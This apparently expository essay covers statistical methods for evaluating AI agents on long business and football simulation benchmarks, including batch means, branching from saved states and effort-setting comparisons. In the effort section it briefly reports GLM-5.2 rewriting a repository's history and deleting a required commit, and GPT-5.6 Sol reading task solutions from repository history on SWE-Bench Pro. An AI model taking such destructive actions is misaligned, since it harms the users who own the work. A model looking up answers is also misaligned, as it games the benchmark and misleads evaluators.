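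Discarding a warm-up period makes sense only if behavior eventually settles, and agents' behavior may not. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 16 of 18 models negotiated worse deals with honest suppliers in the second half of the year than in the first. For 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year. We should check that an agent's notes improve its performance over time before treating the early months as practice.

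Daily profit has no steady state if demand rises every summer, and MSER-5 might delete the spring as though it were a warm-up period. Yearly profit could have a steady state, but measuring it would require runs of several years, with the first year or two deleted.

### The leader that finished twelfth

Wang and colleagues recorded every model's score at several points in the 20-year football runs. On seed 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro led at years 5 and 10 but finished 12th of 15. Fable 5, the eventual winner, was fifth at year 5.

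The table below shows the rank correlation between the ranking at each point and the final ranking. It includes a separate run in which the 15 models and a scripted manager competed in one league. The paper reports the seed 1 figures for years 5 and 15, and we calculated the others from its published scores. The last column shows the correlation we would expect if the score were the sum of 20 seasons of pure luck.

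| Year | Seed 1, scripted rivals | Shared league | Pure luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The correlation would rise even if all the models were equally good, because the standing at year 15 already includes 15 of the 20 seasons. The rise on seed 1 is therefore not evidence that skill takes a long time to show.

The correlation of 0.19 is lower than pure luck would produce, but it comes from only 15 models in one world, and its 95% interval is about −0.4 to 0.65. In the shared league, Fable 5 led at all four recorded points, including the end. Two models that the league's boards permanently fired stayed near the bottom afterward, which raises the later correlations. Still, the league results are some evidence that early standings can be informative.

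### Noise or strategy?

The changes on seed 1 have two plausible explanations. Early scores may be mostly noise, in which case repeating the runs would give a different order at year 5. Or some models may follow strategies that give up early success for later gains, in which case the same models would lead early and fall behind later every time.

The scores were close enough for noise to matter. At year 5, ten of the 15 models were within 4.7 points of one another, and DeepSeek led by only 1.8.

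But DeepSeek's later decline seems partly due to its strategy. At year 10, its club had the highest net worth, 638 million credits, but its players were worth only 111 million, compared with 218 million for Fable 5's. By year 15, DeepSeek's players were worth 110 million and Fable 5's were worth 443 million. DeepSeek also averaged about 79 points over all three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so its weak finish on seed 1 was typical. We can't tell from this whether its early lead was typical too.

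Repeated runs of each model on the same seed would separate the explanations. The relevant formula is approximately:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(early ICC × final ICC)

The true correlation is between the models' average scores over many runs at the two points. The single-run ICC measures how repeatable the scores are at each point. If the ICC is 0.3 early and 0.6 at the end, even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as about 0.42. If the early ICC is 0.9 and the observed correlation is still low, the models' strategies work best at different times.

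The early and final scores have to come from different runs, because luck in year 3 of a run affects both its year-5 score and its final score. With ten runs per model, the number Pan and colleagues used in their market, researchers could take early scores from five runs and final scores from the other five. A 20-year football run costs between $18 and $191, so ten runs of all 15 models would cost less than $29,000. Repeating the comparison on a few more seeds would show whether the answer depends on the world.

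The football simulator can replay a run exactly from its log, which allows a more direct experiment. Researchers could restore DeepSeek's club as it was at year 10 and have Fable 5 manage it for the second decade, then have DeepSeek take over Fable 5's club in the same way, repeating each swap several times. If Fable 5 usually wins with either club, its advantage comes from how it manages the later years. If DeepSeek's old club does badly under both managers, decisions from the first decade are the more likely cause.

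### What happens near the end

An agent that knows when a run ends should stop making investments that can't pay off before then. In the football benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that Fable 5 made fewer decisions to spend on facilities and young players in the last four years, down from 2.4 a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash made more, up from 2.4 to 3.3, and was still building in year 19.

Models that cut back more tended to score higher. The rank correlation between the size of the cut and the score was 0.58 when both were averaged over the three seeds, but only about 0.3 on each seed separately, which is weak evidence with 15 models.

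Cutting back is good play because the game stops after 20 years. Anyone interested in a continuing business should be wary of a score that rewards it, since it would be bad management for a club that had to play a 21st season.

How a benchmark values unsold stock can also change the ranking. Vending-Bench 2 and *E-Commerce Bench* count it as worth nothing, *StoreBench* uses its salvage value, and *Business Arena* uses 85% of its cost. Suppose one agent ends with $9,000 in cash and stock that cost $1,000, while another has $8,500 in cash and stock that cost $2,000. The first ranks higher if stock counts for nothing, but the second ranks higher, with $10,200 to $9,850, if stock is valued at 85% of cost.

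To measure a continuing business, a benchmark could keep running after scoring stops, without telling the agent when that happens. The agent would then have no reason to trade differently in the last scored weeks.

### Shorter runs, but more of them

Shortening runs is tempting because a quarter of the length buys about four times as many, but the extra runs don't always help.

Suppose a budget pays for ten full-year runs of each model or forty quarter-year runs. Over a full year, the better model's expected lead is $4,000 and the standard deviation of a single run is $5,000, so ten runs each give an expected lead of 1.8 standard errors. Here are three possibilities for the quarter-year runs:

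| What happens in the first quarter | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Lead in standard errors, 40 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead grows steadily and each day's luck is independent | $1,000 | $2,500 | 1.8 |
| The lead grows steadily and early luck keeps paying every day | $1,000 | $1,250 | 3.6 |
| The better model is still investing | −$500 | $2,500 | −0.9 |

Shortening the runs doesn't change the precision if each day's luck is independent, but doubles it if early luck keeps affecting later results. If the better model is still investing when the short runs end, they favor the worse model, no matter how many runs there are.

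Wang and colleagues conclude from seed 1 that a shorter horizon would have produced a different ranking. That may be true, but the score at year 5 of a 20-year run can differ from the result of a five-year benchmark, because agents that knew they had only five years might have spent less on facilities and done better at year 5. To find out, researchers have to tell the agents about the shorter horizon.

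*CEO-Bench* (2026) cut its business simulation to 50 days, a tenth of the original length. None of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with. The paper concludes that most models are weak at pursuing short-term goals. But 50 days may be too short for most investments to pay back, in which case the short version would favor agents that spend as little as possible. Running a scripted agent that does almost nothing would help check this.

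*StoreBench* compares tasks of 30 to 45 days with a full year. Raghuvanshi and colleagues say the short-task order doesn't carry over, but their scores show more agreement than that suggests. The rank correlation for the seven models is 0.75, and the same four models take the top four places in both. Those four score between 0.966 and 0.976 over the full year, so their order there means little. The year-long runs also used a different harness and effort setting, which could explain some of the changes in rank.

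Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped the most, from fifth place to last. In four of its nine year-long attempts, it stopped running the shop because it believed a background program was doing so, and those attempts averaged about 0.1. The other five averaged 0.799, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Short tasks might never reveal such a failure. But the agent waited by using a scheduling tool in the new harness, so the harness may have contributed to the failure as much as the run's length did.

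An agent can also fail long runs without having a weakness specific to them. If it completes each stage of a project 97% of the time, it will complete ten stages in a row only 74% of the time. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) therefore proposes testing agents on short stages that start from saved checkpoints, using the results to predict the success rate on full runs, and comparing that prediction with the actual rate. If the predicted rate is 72% and the actual rate is 30%, the 42-point gap reflects what the short tests failed to capture.

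Benchmark designers could use the same approach to decide whether shorter runs are good enough. They would run a few models at full length, including pairs with similar scores, and check whether the short runs rank them in the same order. They would have to repeat the check for new models, because short runs would underrate a model that invests more patiently than its predecessors.

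## Can one long run stand in for many independent ones?

One long run can replace many independent ones only when it measures something that settles into a steady state, and the final score of most business benchmarks doesn't. One run of a simulated year yields 365 daily profits, which can make the sample look larger than it is. Simulation researchers have a sound method for learning from a single run, but it relies on conditions that a growing business rarely meets.

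### How 365 days can be worth 19

Daily profits within a run are autocorrelated, meaning that profits on different days are correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent values. If a supplier's price rise lowers profits for a week, the seven low values all result from one piece of bad luck.

Alexopoulos and Kim (2005), in *Review of Advanced Methods for Simulation Output Analysis*, give the variance of an average of n such values:

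(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × the sum of (1 − j/n) × ρⱼ for j = 1 to n − 1]

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single day's profit and ρⱼ is the correlation between profits j days apart. The part before the brackets is the usual variance for independent values, and the part in brackets is the factor by which autocorrelation inflates it.

Suppose the correlation between consecutive days is 0.9 and decays geometrically, to 0.81 for days two apart and 0.73 for days three apart. In a long series, the bracket approaches (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19. The 365 days therefore carry about as much information as 365 / 19, or about 19, independent days.

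If the standard deviation of daily profit is $15, the formula for independent values gives a standard error of $15 / √365, or $0.79. The true standard error is about $3.40, so a confidence interval based on the formula would be less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

### Averaging in blocks

The standard remedy is the method of batch means, which works as follows:

1. Delete the warm-up period.
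2. Divide the remaining days into equal blocks of consecutive days.
3. Average the profits in each block.
4. Check that the averages of neighbouring blocks are nearly uncorrelated.
5. Treat the block averages as independent observations and calculate a t-interval from them.

This works because most days in one block are far from most days in the next. Only the days near the border are strongly correlated, and they make up a smaller share of a longer block.

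For example, suppose a shop trades for a year. We delete the first five days and divide the other 360 into ten blocks of 36. The average daily profits in the blocks are $37, $34, $26, $29, $33, $24, $27, $30, $31 and $29. The correlation between neighbouring blocks is about 0.09, which is low enough to treat them as roughly independent. The mean is $30 and the standard deviation of the block averages is $3.92, so the standard error is $3.92 / √10, or $1.24. With ten blocks the t multiplier is 2.262, so the 95% interval is $30 ± $2.80.

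If the run is split into many short blocks, the blocks remain correlated and the interval is too narrow. A few long blocks are nearly independent, but there are too few of them to estimate the spread well, so the interval needs a large t multiplier. The next table shows approximate results for 360 days with a standard deviation of $15 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.9.

| Blocks | Days in each | Correlation between neighbouring blocks | Typical margin | Chance that the interval contains the true mean |
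|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 1 | 0.90 | $1.50 | 34% |
| 30 | 12 | 0.47 | $4.50 | 80% |
| 10 | 36 | 0.17 | $6.40 | 91% |
| 5 | 72 | 0.08 | $8.30 | 94% |

*Thirty Years of “Batch Size Effects”* (Nelson, 2011) explains why there is little reason to want many blocks. In 1982, the simulation researcher Bruce Schmeiser calculated how much extra blocks would help if their averages were independent. The expected margin is 10.1 true standard errors with two blocks, 2.61 with five, 2.20 with ten and 2.03 with thirty, and it cannot fall below 1.96. Going from ten blocks to thirty therefore narrows the interval by only 8%, and Schmeiser concluded that trying to get more than thirty is seldom worthwhile.

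Nelson adds that people sometimes misread this as advice to always use thirty blocks. A run can be too short for thirty blocks, or for any number of them. In the example above, a run would have to last almost three years to give ten blocks with a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbouring blocks.

The check in step 4 can miss this problem. An older algorithm that Nelson describes keeps doubling the block length until a test shows no significant correlation, and fails if fewer than eight blocks remain. But with ten blocks, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 0.3, so the test will usually miss a true correlation of 0.17.

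*N-Skart* presents an automated version for a single series of fixed length. The procedure leaves gaps between blocks and widens them until the block averages pass a test of randomness. It uses the final gap length as the warm-up period, because values that far apart no longer depend noticeably on each other or on the starting state. It then deletes the warm-up and returns to adjacent blocks to use the data in the gaps. Finally, it adjusts the interval for any remaining correlation between blocks and for lopsided block averages. These corrections make the interval more trustworthy, but they still assume that the series has a steady state.

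When a system has a steady state, a single long run can be the better choice. *To Batch or Not to Batch* (Alexopoulos and Goldsman, 2003) compared one long run with several shorter independent runs of the same total length. If the system started in steady state, both designs estimated the mean about equally well, and the independent runs gave more reliable confidence intervals. If there was a warm-up period, the long run often did better because it went through the warm-up only once. For example, discarding a 60-day warm-up removes 600 days of data from ten one-year runs but only 60 days from one ten-year run.

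### When early events never wear off

Batch means requires the series to be stationary, meaning that its distribution and correlations stay the same over time. It also requires events far apart in time to be nearly independent.

Business benchmarks can violate these conditions. Reinvested profits make later profits larger, so the average for the last block reflects how much capital the agent had built up by then. Debts also compound. In *Business Arena*, short-term loans cost 0.15% a day, and the rate rises to 2.5 times normal if the agent pays late.

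The cost of a mistake can also depend on the agent's history. *Business Arena* fines an agent at least $500 for its first sale without a required permit, and the minimum rises by $500 with each further violation until it reaches $2,500. Pan and colleagues report one run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed that it lacked a permit but never applied for one. It committed 34 violations and paid $80,000 in fines, as much as its starting capital.

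Bankruptcy is a more extreme case, because a bankrupt shop can't return to normal trading however long the simulation continues. If we apply batch means to a run that survived, the blocks don't show how likely bankruptcy was. If the run failed, an average over the days before and after the failure describes neither state.

An agent's notes can have lasting effects too. If the agent writes in its first week that a supplier is reliable, it may keep ordering from that supplier all year without checking the alternatives. Agents that know when the run ends may also trade differently in the final weeks, which would break stationarity.

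### A narrow interval around the wrong average

Batch means can fail even when the run looks steady from day to day. Suppose the shop with ten blocks chose its main supplier in the first week and kept it all year. In half of all runs, this model finds a good supplier and earns $30 a day on average, while in the other half it finds a poor one and earns $10. The model's true average is therefore $20 a day.

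In our run, the agent found the good supplier, and batch means gave an interval of $27.20 to $32.80. The blocks were nearly uncorrelated and showed no trend, so the usual checks would show no problem. A run ten times as long would narrow the margin to about $0.90, but the interval would still be centered near $30 because the data contain nothing about the other supplier.

Ten independent runs would reveal the problem. If five found one supplier and five found the other, their mean would be $20 with a margin of about $7.50. That interval is much wider, but it measures the relevant variation, which is between runs.

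If a leaderboard compares two equally good models using one run of each, the models will end up with different suppliers half the time. Batch means would then show a gap of $20 a day with a standard error of less than $2, which looks like overwhelming evidence that one model is better.

The narrow interval estimates how much this particular shop will earn on an average day if it keeps its current supplier. That would be useful to someone buying the shop, but someone choosing a model to start a new shop needs the average over both suppliers.

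Law arranges the data from several runs in a table with one row per run and one column per day. The values in a column are independent and identically distributed, because they come from the same day of separate runs. Ten runs therefore give ten independent observations of the profit on day 200, even if the business never reaches a steady state.

### What a single run can still measure

Batch means is useful for quantities that stay stable during a run, and the tool error rate is a good candidate. In *Business Arena*, 1.23% of MiniMax M3's calls to the simulator failed, compared with 0.10% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. MiniMax M3 made about 2,900 calls per run, so a typical run had about 36 failures. If failures were independent, one run would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.6% for the error rate.

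Failures often come in clusters, for example when an agent repeats the same malformed command, and this interval is then too narrow. Dividing the calls into ten blocks of 290 and comparing their failure rates accounts for the clusters. This would work less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only about four failures per run, so most blocks would contain none.

The error rate also has to be stable, which we can check roughly by comparing the first half of the run with the second. It wasn't stable in o3-mini's worst Vending-Bench run, where the model stopped making proper tool calls partway through.

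A precise rate from one run may still not be typical of the model. An agent in *Business Arena* can write a program early and use it for thousands of later calls. If that program has a bug, all of those calls share it, and the agent may write a different program in the next run. Comparing the error rates of two models therefore requires several runs of each.

### Branching from a saved state

Another way to get more results from one run is to save it partway through and continue several copies. Pan and colleagues do this in *Business Arena* by restoring the market, the agent's files and the exact text the model would see next. The text is the hardest part, because the harness shortens old messages during the run and the logs and files are not enough to reconstruct the shortened versions.

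The copies, or branches, share everything that happened before the save, so they are not independent replications. If the agent chose a poor supplier on day 3, every branch from day 10 inherits that choice. Branches can still show how much of the variation in final scores arises before the save and how much after it.

To find out, researchers make several independent runs up to the same day, then continue each one several times with fresh randomness. In this invented example, four 30-day runs each split into three branches on day 10.

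| Run | Final scores of its three branches | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115,000, $125,000, $135,000 | $125,000 |
| 2 | $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 | $60,000 |
| 3 | $85,000, $95,000, $105,000 | $95,000 |
| 4 | $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 | $80,000 |

Within each run, the variance of the branches is 100, in squared thousands of dollars. This is the late variance. The variance of the four means is 750, but part of that also comes from late events, because each mean averages only three branches. The early variance is therefore:

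early variance = variance of the means − late variance / branches per run

This gives 750 − 100/3, or about 717. The first ten days account for 717 / (717 + 100), or 88%, of the variance in final scores. This estimate is rough because it uses only four early histories, and the true early standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the estimated one. Adding new runs from day 0 would improve the estimate much more than adding branches. Saving each run at several points, such as days 5, 10 and 20, would show more precisely when the differences arise.

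The standard error of the model's mean is √(750/4), or about $13,700. Treating the twelve final scores as independent runs would understate it, giving about $7,600. The twelve branches provide only about as much information as 4.4 independent runs.

Branches are also an inefficient way to estimate the mean. The experiment simulates 280 days, 40 before the split and 240 after it, while 4.4 full runs would give the same precision in about 131 days. Branching is more efficient when most of the variance arises late. If the early variance were only 10% of the total, the most efficient number of branches per run for this split would be about two.

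### Searching for a better run

Researchers can also use branching to raise a score instead of measuring it. Pan and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3.8 Max Preview with a method they call trace search. The search keeps two copies of the business at a time. It continues each in three different ways for a fixed number of days, keeps the best two of the six results, and repeats this until day 30.

The experiment compared searches that selected the best copies either every day or every five days with the best of six ordinary full runs. Each approach used 180 simulated days in total.

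| Approach | Final net worth |
|---|---|
| Search with selection every five days | $108,878 |
| Search with selection every day | $93,111 |
| Best of six independent runs | $93,268 |

Pan and colleagues see this as evidence that the benefits of decisions in the simulation take time to appear. A business that has just spent its cash on good stock may look worse the next day than one that has bought nothing. After five days, there has been more time for deliveries and sales, so it is easier to tell which decision was better. That explanation is plausible, but each search was run only once, with one model and one budget.

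The gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The five-day search finished about $15,600 ahead of the best independent run, while the same model's ten leaderboard runs had a standard deviation of $50,974. We don't know how much repeated searches would vary. Even if their standard deviation were only $20,000, detecting a $15,600 difference between daily and five-day selection with 80% power would take about 25 searches of each kind.

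The six independent runs may also have been unlucky. The ten leaderboard runs averaged $89,423, although seven ended below $80,000. The other three must have averaged more than $111,000, so at least one ordinary run beat the five-day search. If 70% of runs end below $93,268, all six will do so about 12% of the time. But the search experiment used a different harness from the leaderboard, which could also explain the lower scores.

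Even if five-day selection is better, its result doesn't belong beside the average of ordinary runs on a leaderboard. The search used six times as many simulated days as one run and discarded the weaker branches. Its score estimates what the model can achieve with that search procedure and budget, and measuring the search's average score reliably would require repeating the whole search from day 0.

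## When do effort settings really change a model's score?

An effort setting controls how much a model reasons within a single run before it acts, whereas trace search uses extra computation on several copies of a business. More effort can raise a score a lot if the model has room to improve and enough time and tokens to use the extra reasoning. But many published comparisons include only one run per setting, which is too few to tell whether effort caused the difference in scores.

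### What the setting changes

Developers implement effort settings in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords in training, Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the reasoning, and Kimi K3's training penalized attempts that exceeded a token budget. None of these methods guarantees that a higher setting does better on every task.

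Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. On the programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, raising effort increased the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Agents also checked their own work more. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna needed about four times as many calls as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

In a business simulation, extra reasoning could have lasting benefits. For example, an agent that compares more suppliers in its first week may get a lower price all year. The business benchmarks described so far don't show whether this happens, because Pan and colleagues ran every model at its highest effort setting and *E-Commerce Bench* used each provider's default. In the football benchmark, Wang and colleagues found no correlation between the number of tokens a model used and its score. But they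 were comparing different models, so their result doesn't show how a given model's score would change if it reasoned more.

### How more effort can lower a score

Reasoning often counts towards the same output limit as the answer, so a model at high effort can be cut off before it finishes. This happened when the software company Latitude first ran Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. If Latitude had counted that run, it would have looked like a failure of reasoning. Time limits can also cut runs short. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents eight hours to predict how laboratory experiments will rank, and describes one run at maximum effort that took 6.6 hours.

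*E-Commerce Bench* allows 4,000 turns, and its longest run took 3,599, so no run reached the limit. If a higher effort setting had made that run take 12% more turns, it would have hit the limit before the end of the shop's year.

The extra work can also do damage. In a task to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed in a run at lower effort. In the maximum-effort run, it did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit it had to keep.

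Higher effort may even raise a score because the agent looks up the answer more often. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, agents could find the correct solution in the repository's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted web access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

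### Twenty-one of 36 comparisons

The best-known evidence against higher effort comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which compared a lower and a higher effort setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy at the higher setting was equal or lower in 21 of them. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties, so the count doesn't establish this.

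The four models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. The Claude models ran both without reasoning and at a "high" setting of 4,096 reasoning tokens, which is small by the standards of late 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues say they ran most evaluations only once because of high costs, so a typical comparison uses one run of a benchmark at each effort setting. Single runs could easily produce this result even if effort made no difference. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, as their version of SWE-bench Verified does, and results on one task have a standard deviation of 34 points between attempts, as the repeated runs on the full benchmark imply. The gap between two runs' scores then has a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

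| True gain from higher effort | Chance that one pass each shows no gain | Expected number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 56% | 20 |
| 2 points | 44% | 16 |
| 10 points | 9% | 3 |

The first chance is above 50% because two equally good settings sometimes tie. The observed 21 is about what we would expect if effort had no effect, but it also fits a small gain. It is good evidence only against large gains across most of these combinations.

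### Gains that are too large to be luck

In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application 90 times. Forty-eight of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7, six for each combination of two effort levels and four conditions. The table shows how many applications met all 14 requirements on the first try.

| Condition | High effort | Extra-high effort |
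|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With a browser testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With a long prompt about visual design | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| With a short version of that prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

In Mehta's main comparison, which covers the first three rows, perfect runs rose from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. If effort made no difference, a gap that wide would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The median cost rose by only 9 to 29%, depending on the condition.

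In the same runs, the total score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42. An agent that fixed a fault after one correction kept two of the three points, so the total reflected little of the difference. The study also covers only one application and compares effort settings on only one model, and one person graded how well the applications worked.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested a preregistered prediction, which rules out choosing a favorable comparison afterwards. On 38 scientific tasks, the ranges of values that Claude Opus gave as answers scored 23 times better at maximum effort than at the default (95% interval 16 to 33). The share of submitted ranges that contained the true value rose from 62% to 99%, or to 93% if unsubmitted answers count as misses.

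The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, instead varied the total number of tokens an agent could use before the evaluation stopped it. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising this budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of programming tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. Newer models gained more than older ones.

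AISI plots the share of tasks solved so far against the tokens used. Such a curve can't fall, because an agent that has solved a task within 1 million tokens has also solved it within 10 million. The curves show how many successes a tight token limit would miss, but not whether a higher effort setting would have led the agent to make worse decisions. Some of the extra tokens may also go to new attempts at the same task, whereas an agent running a business can't start over halfway through the year.

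### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from treating effort and budget as the same thing. Effort affects how many tokens a model tends to use, while the budget determines when it has to stop. An agent at high effort may do worse than one at low effort if both can use only 1 million tokens, and better if both can use 10 million.

The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Latitude gave Claude Opus 5 six bugs to fix at each of five effort levels, with tests that the agent could run. The agent fixed every bug in all three attempts at each level, so extra effort couldn't raise the score. Latitude then removed the tests for one bug and ran the agent 13 times at each level. From the lowest level to the highest, it succeeded 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 times.

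Latitude concludes that effort matters little when an agent can test its work, while AISI says extra computation seems to help most in such cases. The findings conflict because Latitude's tasks were too easy to show a gain once the agent had the tests and scored perfectly. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of software revival, found unchanged scores at five effort levels for the same reason and warns against concluding that effort doesn't matter.

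The failed attempts without tests usually diagnosed the bug correctly, then rewrote a second file and broke something else. The successful attempts at maximum effort made a small change and left the second file alone. The agent had been instructed to change as little as possible, and Latitude suspects that higher effort made it follow that instruction more closely. Without that instruction, higher effort might have led to more unrequested changes.

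A result of no gain can still be informative if the test covers enough tasks. Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra once per task at medium and maximum effort on 100 public tasks. Maximum effort took 4.8 times as long in the median case, but the 95% interval excluded a gain of more than 0.031 on a score where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores were far below 1, so the model had room to improve. The agents often relied on simple rules of thumb, or calculated quantities that didn't determine the outcome, and more reasoning from the same wrong assumption may not help.

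### Could an effort ranking reverse?

There seems to be no published case from a business or game simulation in which single runs favored one effort setting and repeated runs favored another. Few researchers have run the repeats that would reveal such a case.

The closest evidence comes from other long tasks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. If the two settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that tasks in four runs on another programming benchmark switched from success to failure about as often as expected by chance.

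The next table shows the risk for a business simulation. We assume normally distributed results with a standard deviation of $40,000 between runs, which is close to the typical figure in *Business Arena*.

| True gain from higher effort | Wrong order with one run each | A second pair of runs reverses the first | Wrong order with ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 43% | 49% | 29% |
| $20,000 | 36% | 46% | 13% |
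| $40,000 | 24% | 36% | 1% |

Even when higher effort raises the score by $20,000 on average, repeating a single-run comparison would reverse the result almost half the time. So a reversal wouldn't show that either experiment had gone wrong.

### The luckiest of five settings

Testing several settings and publishing only the best score causes a different error. Suppose a model has five settings, each with a true average of $100,000. One run of each might give $55,000, $80,000, $100,000, $120,000 and $145,000. The top setting is no better than the others, but its published score is $45,000 above its true average.

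The average size of this excess is:

excess = c × standard deviation / √(runs per setting)

Here c is the expected value of the highest of several draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws.

| Equally good settings | c | Excess with one run each | Excess with ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | $22,600 | $7,100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $33,900 | $10,700 |
| 5 | 1.16 | $46,500 | $14,700 |

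The $46,500 excess is larger than the gap between any two neighboring models in the *Business Arena* table. If a developer reports the best of five single runs and an equally good rival model is run only once, the developer's model finishes ahead five times out of six.

The excess is smaller when one setting is clearly better than the others, because that setting usually gets the top score without much luck. But the researcher doesn't know in advance whether one is clearly better. The same problem arises when someone picks the best of several prompts or harnesses.

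The remedy is to choose the setting with one set of runs and measure it with another. In the example, the researcher would select the setting that earned $145,000, run it ten more times and report only the new average. That average would probably be near $100,000, with a standard error of about $12,600. Including the original winning run would inflate the average by about $4,200.

Fresh runs remove the bias from the published score, but if the first set of runs was small, the chosen setting may still be worse than one the researcher rejected. The fresh runs should also use different worlds, because the setting may have scored highest by suiting the worlds in the first set.

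### Testing every model at every setting

A factorial design tests every combination of the things that vary. Two models and two effort levels make four combinations, and each is run on the same set of simulated worlds. The entries in this invented example are true average profits.

| | Low effort | High effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $100,000 | $130,000 | $30,000 |
| Model B | $110,000 | $120,000 | $10,000 |

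Going from low to high effort raises A's score by $30,000 and B's by $10,000, so the average effect of effort is $20,000. The interaction between model and effort is the difference between the two gains, which is also $20,000. The interaction matters here because the ranking depends on effort, with B ahead at low effort and A ahead at high effort.

The design is efficient because each run contributes to both the comparison of models and the comparison of settings. But the interaction is harder to measure. Let σ be the standard deviation of single runs and n the number of runs in each combination. For independent runs, the variances are:

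average effect of effort: σ²/n

interaction: 4σ²/n

The average effect is the mean of the two models' gains, and taking the mean halves the random error each run contributes. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, so it includes the full error from all four average scores. Its standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

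With σ at $40,000, the usual sample-size formula gives 32 runs per combination, or 128 in total, to detect an average effect of $20,000 with 80% power. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes 126 runs per combination, or 504 in total. If the gains were $25,000 and $15,000, the average effect would still be $20,000, but the interaction would be only $10,000 and would take about 16 times as many runs to detect as the average effect. Shared worlds would reduce these numbers if they made the scores more strongly correlated.

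Mehta's results show how easily an interaction can appear in a small sample. Extra-high effort raised the share of perfect runs by 61 points in the first three conditions but didn't change it with the short design prompt. The difference between these effects has a standard error of about 25 points, so it seems to be fairly good evidence of an interaction. But the short prompt paraphrases part of the long one, so it makes sense to group the two. With that grouping, extra-high effort raised the share by 58 points without a design prompt and 33 points with one, a difference of 25 points with a standard error of 22. Mehta also made the short-prompt runs several weeks after the others, so something else may have changed.

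*SWE-Test* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It gave GLM-5.1 60 attempts at each of three effort levels, both with and without feedback. From low to medium to high effort, the model's success rate rose from 25.0% to 28.3% to 38.3% with feedback, but went from 6.7% to 3.3% to 18.3% without it. The paper concludes that the effect of effort depends on the feedback available. But the dip at medium effort comes from two successes instead of four, and the total gain from low to high effort was almost the same with feedback (13.3 points) as without it (11.7 points).

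A large factorial experiment can estimate the average effect of effort without repeating every exact combination of settings. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two agents at three effort levels on different tasks, goals and datasets, for 144 runs in total. They ran each combination once, but every effort level had six runs for each agent, task and goal. Those six runs used different datasets, much as runs of a business benchmark might use different worlds. Without repeats, however, they couldn't separate run-to-run luck from differences in how effort worked on each dataset.

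### Three ways to match effort fairly

The simplest rule is to run every model at the same named setting. This shows users what they will get if they choose "high", but two models set to "high" may reason by different amounts. The software that Kapoor and colleagues used set "high" to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. For this reason, He and colleagues treated effort as a separate scale for each agent.

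Another rule is to compare models at the same cost per run. The true average scores in the next example are invented, and the cost of one run is in brackets.

| Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $6,000 ($50) | $7,000 ($100) |
| High | $7,500 ($100) | $8,000 ($300) |
| Maximum | $7,800 ($200) | $9,000 ($800) |

B wins at every named setting, but A wins if a run can cost at most $100. The same-cost rule suits someone with a fixed budget. To apply it, researchers should measure each model's score and cost at several settings and compare the points with similar costs. Stopping every run at $100 would be a different test, because the cutoff could leave the shop without a manager from October onward. The result also depends on prices, which can change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that o3's price fell by 80% after its release.

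Retries have to count towards the cost too. Sun and colleagues tried starting each task at the lowest effort and repeating it at the highest only if an external check found a failure. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest setting. Some of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself, so a fairer test of effort would also allow a retry after a first attempt at the highest setting. The method is of little use when a failed attempt can't be repeated, as when a business has a bad year.

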